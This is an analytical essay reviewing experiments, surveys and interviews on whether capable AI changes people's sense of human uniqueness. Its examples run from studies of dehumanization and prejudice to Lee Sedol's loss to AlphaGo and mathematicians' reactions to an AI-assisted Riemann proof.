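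Two later studies gave people choices with real consequences. In one, 280 people read an article about AI that ended by describing either its astonishing ability to understand and even "feel" emotions or its failure to do so. They rated a typical person from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being). The average rating was 78 among those who had read about emotional AI and 83 among the rest. Everyone then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose a gift card they might win. In the first group, 65 percent chose Amazon's card, compared with 52 percent in the second. In the other study, 331 people read about a virtual assistant for customer service and could give a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for the human staff. Of those who read that the assistant responds to customers' emotional needs, 37 percent donated, compared with 50 percent of those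 who read that it writes summaries.

These differences in behaviour are larger than the differences in how people rated human beings, and something else may have contributed to them. Amazon is a technology company, so an enthusiastic article about AI might make its gift card more attractive. In the donation study, participants who read about summaries learned that these save customers from repeating themselves to a human operator, which reminded them of the staff just before the request for money. Neither objection applies to the first study, in which everyone read the same description of Atlas. Several of the main results are also only just statistically significant, though Kim and McGill preregistered all five studies.

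Kim and McGill also tested when the effect appears. They asked 651 people to read about an AI therapist, an AI that makes medical diagnoses, or a simple program that analyses surveys. Only the therapist led people to see others as less human, and the effect was small (d = 0.21 compared with the survey program). This suggests that a machine's apparent feelings do more to change how people see one another than its intelligence, which was what worried Russell and Norvig. ELIZA's best-known script, which alarmed Weizenbaum, also played a therapist.

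In another of the studies, with 451 people, the effect reversed when participants watched the Atlas videos and also read that the robot could see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray. The dancing robot now led people to see others as *more* human (d = 0.37), presumably because it was so clearly not human itself. This might mean that superhuman AI would be less of a problem than human-like AI, though people never prided themselves on X-ray vision, and a machine that is superhuman at conversation may not seem so alien.

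These studies found the harm described in the fourth link, but it did not come about through the third. Participants who read about emotional AI rated a typical person at 78 and AI at 41, so they still saw a wide gap between the two. Measures of threat did not explain the results either. People can apparently treat others a little worse while still largely believing in human uniqueness, which fits Weizenbaum's view of the harm better than the textbook's.

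Seeing people as machine-like may also lead to treating them worse. Stanley and Kay (2024), in *Dissociations between animalistic and mechanistic dehumanization in the context of labor exploitation*, ran eight studies with 5,923 people and found that participants objected less to the exploitation of workers who seemed to lack emotion and warmth.

In four experiments with 2,702 people, Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. They found that autonomy did more to make the AI seem threatening, while sentience did more to make people think it deserved moral consideration. Kim and McGill's results suggest that concern for a machine that seems to feel might sometimes come at the expense of other people, though it does not have to.

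### Robots as a common rival

Jackson, Castelo and Gray expected thinking about robots to reduce prejudice between people by strengthening what they call panhumanism, a sense of closeness to all other humans. Christians and Muslims, for example, may seem more alike when compared with a machine, because both are made of flesh and blood.

Six studies with about 3,300 people in all examined how thinking about robots affects prejudice towards other people. In one, 323 people read either an article about robots taking over human jobs or one that dismissed the idea as a fad. Those who read about robots taking over jobs reported less anxiety about immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations, and fewer objections to having them as neighbours. Both effects were small (d = 0.22). In another study, 599 people rated how they would feel about members of such groups as a doctor,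 a military commander or a child's spouse. When the questionnaire also asked about a humanoid robot in these roles, people rated the human groups almost 8 points higher on a 100-point scale. That may be partly because of how people use rating scales, since almost any person seems more acceptable in these roles when compared with a robot.

The most elaborate study used an economic game. Participants acted as treasurer of an imaginary future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 members, shown in photographs with their job titles. In an all-human community, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than white workers. When robots also lived and worked there, the gap was $1.29, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap for Asian workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change could have been due to chance.

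The next study was meant to show why this happens, but it is the weak point in the evidence. Jackson and colleagues asked 583 people to write about the growing robot workforce, a time when they were anxious, or breakfast. Those who wrote about robots then put about one more group, out of twelve, in the same box as themselves than the others did, and people who included more groups were less prejudiced. But writing about robots had no overall effect on prejudice. The researchers suggest that sorting groups into boxes distracted participants from the robots. That is possible, but the support for the claim that robots reduce prejudice still has to come from the other studies.

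These findings are compatible with Kim and McGill's. Jackson and colleagues presented robots as outsiders and measured how people treat one human group compared with another, whereas Kim and McGill presented machines that resemble people and measured how human people in general seem. People may feel more united when they see machines as clearly separate from them, but see one another as slightly more mechanical when that distinction is less clear.

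Other researchers have found that robots can also make people more hostile to each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Rage Against the Machines* reports twelve studies in which Monica Gamez-Djokic and a colleague linked resistance to automation with antipathy toward immigrants. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes a study by Adam Waytz and colleagues in which people who imagined a robot taking their job were more likely to decide that immigrant workers should lose their jobs first.

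IFOW's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* summarizes Jackson and colleagues' explanation for such conflicts. In their account, people who experience automation as an abstract trend that slowly removes jobs blame other people, but those who picture a robot replacing a worker may feel solidarity. The study that Esade describes does not fit this well, since its participants did picture robots replacing workers. The task participants are given may matter more, because choosing who should lose a job first forces them to rank workers, while dividing bonuses lets them be fair to everyone.

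### Defending creative work

If people rest their standing on a special capacity, as the first link requires, they should resist when a machine appears to have it. Artistic creativity is a good test. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 1,708 people and found that people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) note in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* that this bias was strongest among those who believe creativity is unique to humans and essential to being human.

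Since the picture was the same, the label must have caused the difference. Some people may be protecting human uniqueness, while others may value a picture as a message from another person, as Mounk suggested readers value poems. The link with beliefs about creativity supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

In three experiments with 651 people in the United States and Britain, Carson and colleagues compared how creators felt about creative work they did with and without AI. Creators felt that the AI-assisted work was less authentic and less connected to themselves. They reported less enjoyment and intrinsic motivation, and more guilt, shame and disgust, which the researchers call "existential ick". Creators' sense that the work contained less of their love statistically explained part of the loss of authenticity, even after controlling for effort and quality.

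This is evidence of harm because it supports Mounk's worry that writers may stop finding the work meaningful, but it is weaker evidence that people lose their sense of human uniqueness. A person can feel that a poem is not really theirs without concluding anything about humanity, and might feel much the same if a friend had written half of it.

Carson and colleagues also describe how creativity researchers have responded to AI. The field's standard definition calls something creative if it is original and effective, and AI now meets both conditions. Some researchers have proposed adding authenticity, which would exclude AI again. The old definition may have left something out, but they noticed this only after a machine had satisfied it. Santoro and Monin's participants made a similar change when they gave more weight to humour and love.

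People can also deny that a machine has the ability at all, which blocks the second link. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies of people who believe that AI can gain only at the expense of humans. This zero-sum belief makes AI seem more of a threat to human identity, and people respond by denying its competence and refusing to identify with it. The effect is stronger when the AI is superior or the task is one that humans and AI share, and weaker when the task is dangerous. Wang presented the work as a conference poster, and the abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much denial there is. Still, the studies give some experimental support to the suspicion that doubts about AI come partly from hurt pride.

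### How long the effects last

Kim and McGill, Jackson and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all questioned participants in the same session in which they showed them a machine or an article, so they did not test whether the effects last. A shift of a third of a point on a rating scale may fade the same day without changing a person's lasting beliefs about what human beings are. Kim and McGill say only that brief exposure changed attitudes "at least transiently".

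The control group in Xu's first experiment read nothing, but its members already lived in a world with ChatGPT and Ernie Bot, and they credited robots with a good deal of agency. They still rated agency about as essential to humans as did people who had just read that robots were primitive. If knowing about capable machines permanently made people see agency as less essential to humans, the control group's ratings should have been closer to those of people who had read about advanced robots. With 80 people in each group, this only weakly suggests that the effect depends on having the machine freshly in mind.

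Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and in their summary for SPSP they ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. Daily conversation might keep the threat in mind, so that small effects add up over years, or the novelty might wear off. To find out, researchers could assign some people to use an emotionally fluent chatbot for several months and others to go without, then ask both groups what they think of other people.

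Most participants in the studies of redefinition and dehumanization also did not interact with a machine. They read a few paragraphs or watched a short video, and they had nothing to lose if the machine was good. Balwit, by contrast, felt humbled by a machine that did her own job and that she used every day.

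## What surveys and people overtaken by AI report

Surveys can reach people who already use AI in daily life, and interviews can reach people whose skill a machine has overtaken. Few of the experiments studied either group. But surveys and interviews have no control group, so causes are harder to establish. Also, people who describe what they lost to AI are often talking about a job or a reputation rather than a belief about humanity.

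### Teenagers, students and the public

*Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents* (Pan, Xu and Ward, 2025) surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. The adolescents rated, from 0 to 10, how far a human can "plan and do things on purpose" (agency) and feel emotions, sensations and drives (experience), then rated AI on the same questions. Perceived human uniqueness was the human rating minus the AI rating. On average, humans scored 8.4 for agency and AI scored 4.6. The gap was wider for experience, where humans scored 8.7 and AI scored 2.7.

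Adolescents who used AI more saw a smaller gap between humans and AI. With each step up a five-point scale of AI use, the gap shrank by 0.61 points for agency and 0.79 for experience. Nearly all of this came from higher ratings of AI, since heavy and light users rated humans about the same. On these figures, even the heaviest users would rate humans more than two points above AI on agency and four on experience.

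Pan and colleagues also measured anthropomorphism, the general tendency to see human-like minds in other things, with questions such as whether the wind has intentions. In their best-fitting model, this tendency accounted for the whole link between AI use and the smaller gap. AI use may encourage the tendency, or teenagers who already have it may like AI more. Those who scored high on anthropomorphism also rated humans slightly lower, but careless answers could partly explain this. Someone who ticks the middle of every scale rates humans lower than most respondents do, and AI and the wind higher.

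Older adolescents rated human agency and human experience lower than younger ones did, by 0.30 and 0.21 points per year of age. They did not use AI more or rate it higher. The researchers suggest that stress or a growing awareness of human limits may explain the lower ratings. People can apparently come to think less of human beings for reasons unrelated to AI.

In early 2025, Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues asked 296 students at Polish universities how they felt about working with generative AI as a colleague (*Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, 2025). Their four-item scale, AGAWA, covers whether AI will be useful at work and whether using it there raises moral objections. Students who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were less willing to work with AI, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.23, where 0 means no relation and −1 a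 perfect inverse one). The correlations with anxiety about interacting with AI (r = −0.56) and anxiety about AI with human characteristics (r = −0.44) were much stronger.

Students who were more anxious about interacting with AI also tended to believe more in human uniqueness (r = 0.50). The correlations imply that among equally anxious students, belief in uniqueness would have almost no relation to their attitude (a partial correlation of about 0.07). If this holds beyond Polish students, most people who refuse to work with AI do so because they are uneasy about it, rather than to defend a belief in human uniqueness.

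Larger surveys ask what AI will do to people in general. In July 2025 the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University asked 1,005 American adults (a figure reported by The Center Square) how AI will have changed twelve human traits by 2035. Elon University's *Poll* reports that 42 percent expected the effect on "self-identity, meaning and purpose in life" to be more negative than positive, and 9 percent expected the reverse. Six months earlier, 301 experts had answered the same questions for the center. According to the center's *Graphic*, 39 percent of them expected mostly negative change in identity and purpose, 18 percent mostly positive change, 24 percent an even mix, and 14 percent little or no change.

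More educated members of the public were more pessimistic about human capacities overall, which is unusual in surveys about new technology. Perhaps people who take pride in intellectual skill feel they have more to lose, or more educated people may simply have read more about AI.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Fifty-three percent expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 16 percent expected AI to improve it.

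These worries are about purpose and skill, and a person can have them while firmly believing that humans are unique. Someone who thinks human creativity is irreplaceable has more reason to fear that people will stop practising it. Each group was also surveyed only once, before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so the surveys cannot show whether belief in human uniqueness is falling.

### What Lee Sedol lost

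People whose skills AI has overtaken tend to describe several losses together. They may lose income, because nobody will pay for the skill any longer, or rank, because AI is now better at it. They may also stop believing that humans as a species are special. The risk Russell and Norvig describe concerns only this belief, which people can keep even after losing both income and rank.

Lee Sedol has described such losses for years. He turned professional at 12, won 18 world titles at Go, and lost four of five games to AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became number one he would not be at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019).

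Lee's complaint is about rank, though in an unusual way. He could still have tried to be the best human player in the world. His complaint makes sense only if he had assumed that the best human would be the best player of any kind, which is partly a belief about humans.

In a 2024 New York Times interview, published by The Star as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), Lee said that losing had meant "my entire world was collapsing" and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He also worried about what people value. They "used to be in awe of creativity, originality and innovation," he said, and he thought much of that had disappeared since AI came. This remark comes closest to the loss that Russell and Norvig describe, but it is one man's impression of other people. Lee added that it was important to remember that humans had invented Go and designed the AI that mastered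 it.

By August 2026 Lee Sedol was calling himself, with a laugh, the first person to lose a job to AI. The Korean interview *I Too Lost My Job to AI* (Yeon Ji-an, 2026) gives a more specific reason for his retirement. He had wanted to advance the game and inspire others by showing the way, and his role lost its meaning once he had to follow AI instead. He had learned Go as an art without correct answers, but players now study from what amounts to an answer sheet. Even so, he said he would play AlphaGo again and considered it an honour to have been first.

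Income explains little of Lee Sedol's reaction to losing to AlphaGo, because he chose to leave professional Go, which carried on without him. His older brother Lee Sang Hoon, also a professional, found the 2016 defeat shocking too, but according to The Star, he still plays and trains with AI. Journalists mostly interview Lee Sedol, who quit, so published testimony probably overstates how badly Go players in general took the defeat.

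### How people play Go now

Human Go play has improved since AlphaGo. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Players also took fewer moves to depart from all previously recorded games. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were clearly worse on average than familiar ones, but most of that difference disappeared afterwards.

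Players might just have memorized the program's moves, so the researchers looked at the roughly 60 percent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Those moves had improved too, and so had moves after the twentieth. Memory is little help that late in the game, because 99 percent of games have by then reached a sequence nobody had played before.

As play improved, it also became more uniform. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the standard corner opening patterns in professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. The four most popular patterns made up about 8 to 13 percent of the total before strong Go programs became publicly available, and up to 37 percent soon afterwards. The best players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns accounted for 67 percent of openings among the top tenth of players and 53 percent among the bottom tenth.

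So players do more that is new to Go, while their openings have become more alike. This supports Lee's remark about the answer sheet, at least for openings. It also shows that a person can lose a sense of authorship while the whole profession gets better, and statistics on the quality of play would not measure that loss.

Lee has since become more hopeful. *The More You Use It, the More New "Human Moves" Appear* (Jang Min-kwon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he said players who had studied AI for years were again playing a distinctly human Go. He also compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, to the gap between heaven and earth, and credited AI for it. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported Shin's three-game series against KataGo in July as a historic win. In Kim Eun-young's interview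 *I Didn't Beat AI* (2026), Shin said only that he was sure he had narrowed the gap with AI. A player can apparently take pride in catching up with a machine he still considers stronger.

### Mathematicians after the Riemann proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it passed the checks within a day. The written draft ran to 250,000 pages. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that Alpöge considered the draft "slop" and did not publish it.

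In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) says he found the news disorientating, like waking up to find that a mountain he had always seen from his bedroom window had vanished. He thinks people will remember this as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. That claim is about humans in general, but he then discusses the work of mathematicians. If AI can produce huge numbers of proofs, producing mathematics may no longer be what limits the subject. Yates also compares mathematics to art, which has value even when it has no use. Someone who agrees can welcome a theorem from any source, but may still be sad that finding it did not require a mathematician.

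Terence Tao, one of the most celebrated living mathematicians, had described a similar loss a month before the Riemann proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that there was something romantic about the "heroic age" of lone geniuses, and that in the new era "some things are being lost". In a lecture that summer, Tao had argued that mathematicians should give less credit for solving a problem first and more for digesting proofs, including explaining them, refereeing them and finding the right proof to replace the first one. He proposed this change in how mathematicians earn rank before the Riemann proof, so it was not an excuse for that defeat, though AI was already solving important problems by then.

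Alpöge, who works for the company that built Claude, wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Another mathematician, Kevin Buzzard, said an explanation was still missing: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Cutts describes mathematicians as having been both telescope and astronomer. In this comparison, AI takes over as the telescope, and people still have to make sense of what it finds.

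In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that AI has not put mathematics under threat, because a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. They are right that mathematicians want more than to know that a statement is true. But the 17 million lines do prove the Riemann hypothesis, whatever one calls them, and a model that turned them into fifty clear pages would meet De Toffoli and Duede's standard. That standard therefore protects human mathematicians only while machines explain badly. De Toffoli and Duede also mention the worry that nobody will need human mathematicians, but that worry is about income.

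Curiosity, at least, seems to have survived. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Thorne's talk on the proof "nearly burst the lecture theatre" at Cambridge's mathematics department. None of these mathematicians concludes that human beings matter less, so their reactions do not yet amount to the identity crisis that Cowen and Balwit's essay described. But they spoke before the proof or within days of it, and people who were indifferent or too upset to write left no record.

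### Comparison with the experiments

Participants in the experiments often responded to a capable machine by changing what they counted as essentially human. People with much more at stake do something similar. Lee points out that humans invented the game, and De Toffoli and Duede tie proof to human understanding. Stephen Abram, a librarian and consultant who contributed to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Closing Thoughts*, identifies what is human with emotion, which he notes "we indeed share with the animals". His answer therefore gives up some of the older distinction between people and animals. But people who argue in public have usually thought about the matter, so these positions may be considered views rather than defences against distinctiveness threat.

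Pan and colleagues' survey of adolescents fits less well with Kim and McGill's results on dehumanization, since heavier users of AI did not rate humans any lower. But the survey counted unlocking a phone with one's face as AI use, along with talking to ChatGPT, and Kim and McGill found dehumanization only with machines that seemed to feel. A survey limited to teenagers who confide in chatbots would be a fairer test.

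Lee's interviews also cover a period that no experiment has covered. In 2019 he spoke mainly about no longer being at the top, and in 2024 about a world that had collapsed. In 2026 he described both the meaning he had lost and a human style of play that was coming back. If psychologists had questioned him only once, his answers would have depended heavily on the year.
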